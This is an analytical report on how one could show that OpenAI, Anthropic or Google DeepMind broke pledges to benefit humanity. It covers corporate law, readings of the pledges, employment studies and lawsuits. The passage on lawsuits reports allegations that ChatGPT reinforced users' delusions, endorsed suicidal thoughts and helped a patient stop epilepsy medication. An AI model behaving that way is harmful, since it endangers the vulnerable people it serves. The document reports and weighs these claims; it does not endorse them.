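# What would show that an AI developer broke a pledge to benefit humanity

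## What AI developers have promised

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have said that their work will benefit humanity. The mission of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have made similar statements. In this report, a pledge means any such statement, whether a company filed it with a state government or only posted it on a website.

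Whether a company has broken its pledge depends on what it promised and to whom. A translator who loses her work to an AI system might take the loss as proof that AI has not benefited all of humanity. The company might answer that it never promised anything to each person separately. Judging between them requires knowing the pledge's exact wording and what kind of document it comes from, because the type of document determines who must obey the pledge and who can complain. It also requires a reading, which is one definite interpretation of what the pledge requires. A breach is conduct or an outcome that is incompatible with the pledge under a stated reading.

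### OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". OpenAI (2026) repeated it in the policy agenda it published in June. Fortune (2026) traced earlier wordings through the company's tax filings, but the current wording has legal force in two places.

Since a restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the two have the same mission, and the Foundation appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

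For the Foundation, the mission is a charitable purpose, which is the public aim a nonprofit writes into its founding document, the certificate of incorporation. The directors must use whatever the nonprofit owns to serve that purpose, and no shareholders have a claim on the profits. The campaign Not For Private Gain pointed out in *An Open Letter* that OpenAI's certificate contrasts this purpose with "the private gain of any person". OpenAI confirmed the directors' obligations in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which it signed so that the state would not object to the restructuring. Under that agreement, the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, to the mission and to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest.

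In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice identified OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits from elsewhere. These two elected officials are the main people who can hold the Foundation to its purpose, since the beneficiaries cannot all go to court.

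The same sentence has a weaker effect on OpenAI Group, which is a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Article III of the Group's certificate names OpenAI's mission as that benefit. Unlike a charity's directors, who must put the charity's purpose first, a PBC's directors may give up some of the public benefit for profit, as long as they really do weigh the two.

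The California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI gives the Group's directors less discretion on safety and security, where they must consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders. The agreement also requires the Group to get the Foundation's written approval before amending the mission sentence, and the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting.

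### OpenAI's Charter and principles

OpenAI's Charter is a page of principles for carrying out its mission. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" so that everyone benefits, and promises not to enable uses of AI, including AGI, that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It also says that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it will act diligently to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The remaining principles concern staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities and cooperating with other institutions.

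The Charter's legal force is less clear than the mission's. In the California agreement, OpenAI agreed that the PBC would *publish* the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. The Delaware Department of Justice went further and listed the PBC's *using* those principles among the commitments it had secured. But the Charter is not part of the PBC's certificate, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concluded that the promise to stop competing would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally. An attorney general could therefore try to invoke the Charter as part of what OpenAI agreed to, but a shareholder could not point to it in the certificate. The California agreement also does not list changes to the Charter among those that require 21 days' notice.

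The line about a fiduciary duty to humanity is roughly accurate for the Foundation's directors, who owe duties to the public. For the Group's directors, it describes a stronger duty than the balancing the law requires of them, except on safety and security.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed *Our principles*, a more recent text than the Charter. It has five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The language is firmest under democratization, where Altman wrote that OpenAI "will resist" AI's potential to consolidate power in the hands of the few, and that key decisions about AI need to come from "democratic processes" and not just from AI labs. Much of the rest expresses hopes. OpenAI wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life", and believes that governments may have to consider new economic models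 for prosperity to be "widely shared".

These principles are only a public statement by the company. The agreements with the attorneys general do not cover them, because the principles appeared six months later. Under the fifth heading, Altman reserved the right to revise them and promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" they change. He gave the example of trading some empowerment for more resilience. The principles are still useful evidence because they show how OpenAI interprets its mission.

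### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is also a PBC, but no nonprofit controls it. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The statement describes the public benefit in Anthropic's certificate as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI, to serve "the long-term benefit of humanity". The programmer Willison (2026) quoted copies of the certificate going back to 2021. The 2021 copy named humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" instead, but the later copies have almost the same wording as the registration statement.

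Anthropic has described its directors' obligation in two compatible ways. The registration statement describes the company as "required to balance" stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* emphasizes what the law "expressly permits", which gives the board "legal latitude". The directors must weigh all three interests, but the law largely lets them decide how much weight to give each, and that latitude matters more than the requirement to anyone trying to prove a breach.

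Enforcement also depends on who can bring a complaint. Attorneys general mainly regulate nonprofits. When OpenAI first proposed a public benefit corporation outside its nonprofit's control, Not For Private Gain objected that only shareholders would have recourse if such a company grossly disregarded its mission. Anthropic is in roughly that position. Its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's stock began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026, so it now has public shareholders too (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

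Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* describes success in more detail than the company's certificate does. Two of its five "pillars" are about who gains: prosperity that "empowers every person to pursue a good life", and benefits "shared by everyone". The other three are about solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safe practice universal and backing it with law, and strengthening democracy and global stability. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that the company directly controls outcomes in some of these areas and depends on partners in others. The pillars are Anthropic's own interpretation of its legal purpose, and it could rewrite them next year.

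Google DeepMind's pledge has the least legal backing. Its *Finding humour in AI* page gives its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and its About page describes its staff as "working to ensure AI benefits everyone". The legal scholar Lévesque (2026), comparing the three developers' statements in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, noted that DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is a traditional for-profit corporation. Such a corporation has no public benefit clause against which a court could test its directors' decisions. Google set a precedent with its motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale but was not legally binding, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). DeepMind's mission is best classed as a slogan that the public can hold Google to but a court probably could not enforce.

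### The difficult words

Most of the trouble in applying these pledges comes from four words in OpenAI's sentence: "ensure", "AGI", "benefits" and "all".

Taken literally, a promise to ensure an outcome is broken if the outcome does not occur, however hard the promiser tried. But one could reasonably conclude from OpenAI's other texts that it has promised only to do its part. In the Charter, OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome", and Altman wrote that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone". Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not use the word "ensure" in their formal statements. They describe a way of working ("responsible", "responsibly") and a goal, so a bad outcome by itself is weaker evidence against them than against OpenAI.

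The term AGI limits what OpenAI's mission covers. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* observed that experts disagree even on what the term means. OpenAI's definition does not specify how to decide when systems have passed "most" such work, or who decides. The company could therefore argue that AGI does not exist yet, so harm from today's products is not harm from AGI and OpenAI does not yet have to fulfil the mission. This defence does not work against the Charter's clause on harmful uses, which covers "AI or AGI". Anthropic and Google DeepMind cannot use it either, because Anthropic's purpose concerns "advanced AI" and Google DeepMind refers simply to AI.

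A benefit is a gain compared with something, but none of the pledges specifies what. The comparison could be with people's lives before the technology arrived, or with the lives they would have had if nobody had built it or if somebody had built it differently. The pledges also leave open what counts as a gain (income, health, freedom) and whether gains of one sort can make up for losses of another, as when a person gets good free medical advice from a chatbot but loses a job to the same technology. Anthropic's phrase "long-term benefit" seems to allow losses now for the sake of larger gains later, possibly to people not yet born. Experts interviewed for the ABC News report thought Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

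A pledge to benefit "humanity" is easier to keep than a pledge to benefit "everyone". If a town builds a bridge and the ferryman loses his living, the bridge still benefits the town, though not every resident. Similarly, a developer could benefit humanity without benefiting everyone. "All of humanity" is between the two. It suggests each person, but a company could still defend it as a statement about humanity as a whole. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use only "humanity" in their formal statements, although both have used "everyone" in less formal places.

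### Five readings

These ambiguities allow at least five readings of a pledge to benefit humanity. Each has some support in the developers' own words, but the phrases differ in legal weight. Only the phrase supporting the Pareto reading comes from a certificate of incorporation.

- On the Pareto reading, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, no one may end up worse off than at the baseline (the situation with which one compares people's actual situation), and at least one person must end up better off. The best support is OpenAI's "benefits all of humanity". Strictly, those words demand even more, because a person whom AI leaves exactly as before has not benefited.
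- On the floor reading, every person must reach a stated minimum of benefit or of protected rights. Altman's "everyone can have an excellent life" fits this best, and it would be a high floor, though "can have" may refer to the opportunity for such a life and not to the life itself.
- On the distributive reading, people must share the gains widely, by some stated measure of shares. The Charter's heading "Broadly distributed benefits" points this way, as does "widely shared" in the 2026 principles.
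- On the side-constraint reading, the pledge rules out certain acts whatever good they would do. The clearest source is the Charter's commitment to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", where "unduly" implies that some concentration of power is acceptable.
- On the procedural reading, certain bodies must make the decisions, on certain grounds and with certain disclosures. Altman's "democratic processes" supports it, and so does the Charter's "primary fiduciary duty", since a fiduciary duty governs whose interests a decision-maker must serve and does not guarantee how the decision turns out.

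## What it takes to show that a pledge was broken

A developer breaks a pledge when its conduct, or the outcome, does not match what the pledge requires under a given reading. International law defines breach in nearly the same way for governments. Under the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state breaches an obligation when its act is "not in conformity with what is required of it". Neither definition includes motive or harm. A developer could therefore do serious harm without breaking its pledge, or break it with the best intentions and without hurting anyone, for instance by skipping a safety review it had promised to hold.

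### What is not a breach

Four other things are easy to mistake for a breach: failing despite proper effort, openly changing one's mind, never having meant the pledge, and doing harm the pledge does not cover.

A surgeon who promises to do all she can, and does, keeps her word even if the patient dies. A developer can use the same defence only if it promised effort rather than an outcome. Which one OpenAI promised depends on what "ensure" means in its pledge.

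A person can also get out of a promise honestly if whoever received it releases them. Contract law has similar exits. Under the model rules for commercial contracts drafted by UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental institute, either side can end an open-ended contract by giving reasonable notice, but can still face claims for earlier failures. These rules do not govern mission statements, but they help show how lawyers think about broken commitments. It is hard to find anyone who could agree to the withdrawal of a pledge to humanity. If a developer could cancel the pledge whenever it liked, the pledge would be little more than a promise to itself, and Thomas Hobbes argued that nobody can be bound to himself alone, since whoever can bind can also release. For OpenAI's mission sentence, the nearest thing to a representative of the public is California's attorney general, who must get notice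 before the wording changes. Altman's 2026 principles are different because he reserved from the start the right to revise them.

Making a pledge insincerely is a different wrong from breaking it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of promising, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out in full, starts from the expectations that a promise creates. Roughly, if Ann deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something, knowing that he wants to be sure of it, she must do it unless he agrees otherwise or she has some special justification. This obligation holds whether or not she privately meant to do it. Emails showing that a company's founders never believed in its mission would therefore prove that they deceived people but not that the company broke its pledge, since it might have kept the pledge anyway, perhaps because its board insisted.

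Finally, people have a duty not to harm anyone, but they owe a promise only to those they made it to. A developer that underpays the contractors who label its training data may wrong them and may break labour law. On most readings, this has nothing to do with its pledge. On the Pareto reading it might, because anyone who ends up worse off counts.

Philosophers would also disagree about whether a statement addressed to all of humanity is a promise at all. Many theories require "uptake", meaning that the recipient knows about the promise and accepts it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, for example, regarded a promise as an invitation to rely on someone. Most people have never read OpenAI's Charter and have planned nothing around it. On a theory like hers, OpenAI's promise was mainly to those who did rely on it, such as employees who took jobs there because of the mission. But the Stanford Encyclopedia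 of Philosophy describes Kyle Fruh's view that oaths, such as the one doctors swear, bind people without being directed at anyone in particular. A pledge to humanity looks more like an oath than a promise between two people. If Fruh is right, a developer can break its pledge even if nobody relied on it, and nobody can release the developer from it.

### Whether "ensure" promises a result

A duty of result is broken when the promised outcome does not occur, and a duty of effort only when whoever owes it does not make a proper effort. A removal firm that agrees to deliver a piano on Tuesday has a duty of result, while a lawyer who agrees to defend a client has a duty of effort.

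UNIDROIT lists four factors for distinguishing a duty to achieve a result from a duty of best efforts: how the contract expresses the duty, the price and other terms, how uncertain the result normally is, and how far the other party can influence performance. On the first factor, the word "ensure" points towards a duty to achieve a result. OpenAI's Charter allows for others to achieve the outcome with OpenAI's help, but it is unclear whether this changes the requirement that the outcome be achieved.

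The remaining factors suggest a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. Nobody paid OpenAI for a guarantee, the result is highly uncertain, and governments have a lot of influence, through their tax and labour laws, over who gains from AI. But UNIDROIT also has a rule that unclear terms count against the party that supplied them, and OpenAI wrote its mission without negotiating it with the public. A strict reader could use that rule to hold the company to a result.

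A court has considered what a duty "to ensure" something requires. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted a treaty under which deep-seabed mining must be "for the benefit of mankind as a whole". States that sponsor mining companies have a responsibility "to ensure" that those companies follow the rules. The chamber decided that this requires states "to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", but not to achieve compliance in every case. The judges thought it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company, but equally unsatisfactory to excuse the state just because the violator was private.

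That reasoning is about responsibility for someone else's conduct, so it fits OpenAI's position towards its users, rivals and the governments that regulate it, none of which it controls. It fits OpenAI's own choices about what to train or release much less well. The most defensible interpretation of "ensure" is therefore that OpenAI owes its utmost effort over what others do with AGI, and something close to achieving the result where the outcome depends on its own decisions. Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave the word out of their formal statements, so they owe only effort.

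UNIDROIT's standard for sufficient effort is what "a reasonable person of the same kind" would do in the same circumstances. This could be too lenient for AI, because if every developer skipped the same precaution, each could point to the others. The standard ITLOS set is harder to evade. It requires stricter diligence for riskier activities, and precautions that were once sufficient may become insufficient as scientific knowledge improves. A state also fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of danger merely because the evidence is incomplete. The chamber cited the International Court of Justice's judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, in which the court said that a party planning works liable to affect the river would not have been diligent if it did no environmental assessment. Similarly, a developer that released a much more capable model without studying whom it might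 hurt would breach a duty of effort, even if the release went well.

Under either kind of duty, some failures are excusable. UNIDROIT excuses a party that was stopped by something beyond its control that it could not reasonably have been expected to take into account when it made the contract. A war might qualify, but competition from other AI companies would not, at least for OpenAI, because its Charter includes a clause about a rival getting close to AGI first.

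### Duties that leave room for choice

Even a sincere developer cannot do every beneficial thing. It might pay for malaria research but not for free software in schools, and if the schools complained, it could point to the malaria research. It could defend nearly any omission this way, so it is hard to see how any omission could break the pledge.

Immanuel Kant dealt with this problem in his account of imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others. A perfect duty, such as repaying a debt, allows no exceptions for what one would rather do. Galvin (2025) explains in *Kant on Imperfect Duties* that an imperfect duty lets people choose both which helpful act to perform and how much to do. Someone who owes five dollars can pay in cash or by cheque, but must pay the full amount. A person who ought to help a visitor can carry her luggage, buy her a drink or, on some occasions, do nothing.

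Scholars disagree about how far the latitude goes. Pauline Kleingeld and Jens Timmermann, whose view is known as rigorism, hold that a person may pass up a chance to help only when another duty gets in the way. They rely on Kant's statement that a wide duty should be taken not as permission to make exceptions "but only as a permission to limit one maxim of duty by another". (A maxim is the principle a person acts on.) Galvin reads this as a warning not to abandon the duty, with one example of how people can do less without abandoning it. He adds that rigorism would leave people almost no time of their own, because there is nearly always someone they could help.

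On the rigorist view, a developer that put revenue ahead of public benefit would have to cite a duty that justified the choice. The directors of a PBC could cite their duty to weigh stockholders' interests. The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, so its directors would need a better reason than money, such as keeping the organization able to pursue its mission at all.

Even on Galvin's more relaxed view, there are two ways to violate an imperfect duty. One is to make it a principle not to help, which Kant counted as a vice rather than a mere lack of virtue. The other is to do too little to count as helping, as in Galvin's example of Elon Musk writing Oxfam a cheque for $5. Other Kantians focus on indifference. *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence* defends people's right to put their own projects first but treats indifference to others as a vice. Stohr (2023), in *Kant,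 Vice, and Global Poverty*, argues that the widespread indifference of the world's rich to the suffering of the poor comes at least partly from vice.

The evidence that a developer broke its pledge will therefore usually be a pattern of decisions rather than a single event. Suppose a company faced forty decisions over five years in which one option was more profitable and another was better for the public, and it chose the profitable option every time. Each choice might be defensible, but together they suggest a policy. An internal document stating that policy would be stronger evidence. A fair count has to include the decisions that favored the public, because a critic who lists only the decisions that didn't can make any company look indifferent.

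This latitude does not apply to promises *not* to do something, such as the Charter's commitment to avoid enabling harmful uses of AI. These work like perfect duties, so one clear violation is enough to show that the promise was broken.

### Whether the pledge is due yet

The defence that OpenAI owes nothing until AGI exists treats AGI's arrival as a suspensive condition, the legal term for an uncertain future event that must happen before an obligation takes effect.

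One weakness of this argument is that OpenAI has defined AGI in two ways. The Charter defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", while *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that was better than people at every kind of thinking but could not lay bricks or care for patients would satisfy the second definition but might not satisfy the first. A developer that decides for itself when AGI has arrived could also keep making its standard stricter. Contract law addresses this problem. Under UNIDROIT's rules, a party that prevents a condition from being met, contrary to good faith, may not rely on the fact that it was not met.

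OpenAI's Charter mentions AGI 12 times, but its 2026 principles give it much less emphasis, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The claim that OpenAI's mission has not started becomes less convincing as the company's own account of that mission depends less on AGI.

The larger weakness is that ensuring an outcome requires work in advance. An engineer who promises to ensure that a bridge will carry lorries has to do the calculations before the bridge opens, and breaks the promise by skipping them. Likewise, the effort that OpenAI promised is due now, even if the outcome is not due yet.

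A developer's preparations can also breach the part of its pledge that is not yet due. While a condition is pending, UNIDROIT forbids a party to undermine, in bad faith, the rights the other side would have once the condition was met. And if it becomes clear before the due date that a party will fail in some fundamental way, the other side can declare a breach without waiting. For example, if OpenAI signed a contract giving one investor all the income from any future AGI, it would be clear before any AGI was built that the gains were not going to everyone. "Clear" is a high standard, though. Someone who has only reasonable grounds for expecting a failure may demand an assurance, which here might be a published plan for sharing the gains, but cannot yet declare a breach.

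### What a claim of breach must state

A claim that a developer broke its pledge has to specify a reading of the pledge, a baseline for comparison, a causal link to the developer, and a date. A complete claim might be, "On the Pareto reading, OpenAI has broken its pledge, because at the end of 2026 this translator was worse off than she would have been without AI, and OpenAI's models caused a substantial part of her loss." If any of these elements is missing, the two sides can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the pledge was broken.

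How much the translator lost because of AI can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose she earned $40,000 a year before AI translation became common and now earns $25,000, which is $15,000 less. Her trade was already shrinking, so without AI she would be earning $38,000, or $13,000 more than she does now. Without OpenAI, other companies' systems would have taken most of the same work, and she would be earning $26,000, only $1,000 more than she does now.

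| Baseline | Her income at the baseline | Her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Her situation before the technology | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| A world without AI translation | $38,000 | $13,000 |
| A world without OpenAI | $26,000 | $1,000 |

OpenAI would naturally prefer the last row, which does isolate the difference OpenAI made. But if every developer used that row, each could show that it had cost her almost nothing, even though together they had cost her $13,000. The middle row avoids this problem but requires a rule for dividing the loss among the companies. The first row is the easiest to measure but the least fair, because it attributes to AI a decline that had begun without it.

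Some readings of the pledge require less evidence. If the pledge rules out certain acts, or requires certain bodies to make the decisions, the developer breaches it by its own conduct, and there is no need to work out what would have happened otherwise.

The date matters because none of these pledges has a deadline, so it is never obvious that a developer is late. When no deadline is set, UNIDROIT requires performance "within a reasonable time", and it counts late performance as a failure to perform. Someone who accuses a developer of breach must therefore say how long would have been reasonable, and why.

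### Claims that no evidence could refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Saying that a developer is keeping its pledge also makes a claim about the world, so it is fair to ask those who defend that claim what would change their minds.

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine showed why the answer is rarely simple. A claim predicts something only in combination with auxiliary assumptions, so when a prediction fails, one can give up an assumption and keep the claim. This is sometimes the right thing to do. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They worked out where an unknown planet would have to be and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they again predicted an unknown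 planet, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist.

Suppose someone shows that, five years after the release of a powerful model, the poorest workers in some country earn less than they would have without AI. A defender of OpenAI could reply that the gains have not reached them yet. The test depends on five years being long enough, and the defender is now asking for more time without saying how much. If that reply failed, the defender could say that the model was not AGI, that a rival's model lowered the wages, or that free medical advice was worth more to the workers than the wages they lost.

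Any of these replies might be true. The Neptune rescue was respectable because it produced a new prediction that could have turned out false. "Their incomes will recover by 2032" is also a prediction of that kind, unlike "they will benefit in the long run." In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list "irrefutability" among the problems that come from setting AI research goals too loosely, and loosely worded pledges have the same problem. Critics can make their accusations just as irrefutable by dismissing every good deed by a developer as public relations.

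### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Most evidence will only make it more or less likely that a developer is keeping its pledge, without proving or disproving it. How much the evidence should change an observer's view depends on how probable that evidence would be if the developer were keeping the pledge, compared with how probable it would be if the developer were not. The following numbers are invented.

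An observer who has settled on a reading of the pledge is 50% confident that a developer is keeping it. The developer then publishes a warm statement about its mission. A developer that was keeping its pledge would publish such a statement with probability 0.95, and one that was not would do so with probability 0.90, since warm statements are easy to make. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's confidence rises to (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90), or about 51%.

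Suppose instead that the developer delays a profitable product for safety, at real cost to itself. The probability of such a delay is 0.4 if the developer is keeping the pledge and 0.1 if it isn't. Starting from 50%, as in every row of the table, the same calculation gives an 80% probability that it is keeping the pledge.

| What the observer sees | Probability if the pledge is being kept | Probability if it is not | New confidence that it is being kept |
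|---|---|---|---|
| A warm mission statement | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| No such statement | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| A costly delay | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% |
| No such delay | 0.60 | 0.90 | 40% |

The absence of a delay lowers the observer's confidence only to 40%, because a developer that was keeping its pledge would probably have had no such delay either. The second row shows that having a mission statement is almost no evidence either way, but lacking one is considerable evidence, because nearly every developer has one. Quietly deleting a pledge would therefore be better evidence about a company than repeating it every year.

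The 80% figure depends heavily on the 0.1 probability that a developer breaking its pledge would announce a similar delay. Companies also delay products that do not work yet or that a regulator has objected to. If the probability were 0.3, the observer's confidence would rise only to 57%. Before giving a delay much weight, an observer should find out what the company lost by it and whether the company had any other reason for it.

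## If no one may lose, or everyone must reach a minimum

On the Pareto and floor readings, a developer owes something to each person separately. One well-documented exception is therefore enough to show a breach, even if a billion users are satisfied.

### The Pareto test

Let bᵢ be how well off person i would be at the baseline, and aᵢ how well off they actually are, counting any compensation they have received. The developer keeps its pledge if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for everyone and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one person. It breaks the pledge if aᵢ < bᵢ for anyone.

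The test counts a person's whole situation, not only their income. The translator in the earlier example earns $13,000 less than she would in a world without AI translation, but she has not lost overall if free AI tutoring for her children is worth more than that to her. If it is worth less, the developer or someone else could still repair the breach by making up the difference. Compensation counts only if she actually receives it and it brings her fully back to the baseline.

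### Young workers

The most detailed evidence about jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far large language models could take over or speed up the work. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

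The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. This makes it hard to name anyone who lost, even if payroll data could show that some people did. A worker replaced by software at least knows which job she lost, but a graduate who never got an interview can't tell whether AI was the reason, and often the employer couldn't either.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and their own checks weaken the case that AI is responsible. In their analysis of firms tracked since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees reduces the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces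 it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The education adjustment could be removing a rival explanation or, if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, part of AI's real effect. Employment trends in exposed occupations also differed somewhat from those in other occupations before ChatGPT existed, especially around the pandemic.

But the gap has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%, long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude instead of working through them with it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same three economists argued that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

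Other researchers doubt that AI is to blame. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews the dispute and cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that advertisements for junior and senior roles in occupations exposed to AI have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

Humlum and Vestergaard came closer to isolating AI's effect in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the technology arrived, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged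 chatbot use.

The Danish records stop in December 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. The design could also miss some harm. A firm that stops hiring because it expects AI to do the work later, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI, may count as a non-adopter.

More recent data from Norway also show little effect. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, studied private-sector jobs there up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3% in the least exposed. They found some decline among young people in particular jobs, such as software development, but no clear decline across the most exposed fifth of occupations, although that estimate is imprecise. They also cite a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues, who found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds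 in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by 5.5% and attributed part of the fall to higher interest rates.

Under the Pareto reading, even a perfect study finding no average effect would not prove that the developers kept their pledge. If half of all chatbot users earned 5% more and the other half 5% less, the average effect would be zero, but half of them would have lost. Among the hundreds of millions of people in exposed jobs, at least one has very likely missed out on work because of ChatGPT and got nothing of equal value in return, but the employment studies cannot identify who.

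### People allegedly harmed by chatbots

Lawsuits do identify individuals who may have been harmed. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

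One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His father told reporters that conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy had convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, December 2026). In another case, Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to come off the medicine that controlled her epileptic seizures. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court had yet tested whether the schedule contributed to her death.

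The Pareto reading also covers people who never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his family alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. If they are right, his mother lost her life because of someone else's conversations. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit brought for Soelberg's estate continue, but he did not decide what caused the deaths. The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* that he rejected an objection about a second lawsuit in state court.

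*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reviews complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, four months after Florida sued on similar grounds. The alleged harms range from encouraging violence to giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, but the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A court could uphold that charge without finding that any particular person ended up worse off.

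*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will probably decide the private negligence and wrongful-death claims, which will depend heavily on the facts of each case. Someone in despair might have died without ever using ChatGPT, but investigators can read the conversations alongside medical records and accounts from people who knew the person. They have no comparable records to show whether AI kept a graduate from getting an interview.

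A verdict would still not settle whether OpenAI broke its pledge. OpenAI could win because it took reasonable care, or because the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, while strict liability applies to defective products. Under the Pareto reading, OpenAI would have broken the pledge in either case if someone ended up worse off.

The number of cases matters too. Suppose an observer thinks there is only a 10% chance, in each of the 33 cases, that ChatGPT made the difference. If the cases were independent, the chance that it made the difference in at least one would be 1 − 0.9³³, or about 97%. They are not fully independent, because many rest on similar claims about how the same product behaves. If ChatGPT made the difference either in all of the cases or in none, the chance would be only 10%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, and an observer who finds it plausible that chatbots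 sometimes make the difference for vulnerable people should put it nearer 97%.

If ChatGPT did cause one of these deaths, no payment could repair the breach. A settlement might compensate the family for its own loss, but it could not return the person who died to the baseline. The breach would remain even if ChatGPT had talked a hundred other people out of suicide, because under the Pareto reading one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss.

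### Whether OpenAI could have meant this

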